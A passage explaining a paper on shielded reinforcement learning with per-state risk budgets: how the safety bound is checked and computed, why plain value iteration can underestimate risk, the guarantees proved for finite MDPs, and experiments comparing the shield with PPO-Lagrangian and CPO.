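With the random branch, the agent has to assign budgets before it knows where it will arrive. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This gives the shield the information about the other branch that it would otherwise lack.

The bound β must also pass the inductive check. The agent then always has a permitted choice, because it can take the action that is safest according to β and set each next state's budget to its β value.

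Ordinary value iteration underestimates risk, which can leave the agent with no permitted action. After six updates from 0, the first robot's computed risk is 0.098 in both the corridor and the ledge, although the true risk is 0.125. With p = 0.1, the shield would accept this start. On the ledge, creeping would need a budget of at least 0.05 + 0.6 · 0.098 = 0.109 and dashing a budget of 0.2, so the robot could do neither.

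The paper proves that every memoryless policy in the extended model, where the state includes the remaining budget, has a risk of at most p. It also proves that the best achievable reward approaches that of the best safe policy as β approaches the true minimal risk, if some policy has a risk strictly below p. Both results assume a finite MDP whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

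The experiments used interval iteration to compute β for six environments, with 81 to about 100,000 states and risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents in most environments, and much more slowly in two where the direct route to the goal crosses lava. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two standard methods that penalise or constrain risk during learning, seemed to learn the safety constraint but didn't maximise the reward in any environment. When the limit was relaxed to 0.5, CPO found the best policy in two simple environments, but took much longer than the shielded agent.

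The paper suggests extending the method to unknown probabilities by repeatedly improving a cautious estimate of the model, updating the shield and improving the policy, in turn. An update during an episode could raise β above the agent's remaining budget and leave the agent without a permitted choice. The program should therefore replace β only between episodes, and only if the new β at the start is still at most p.
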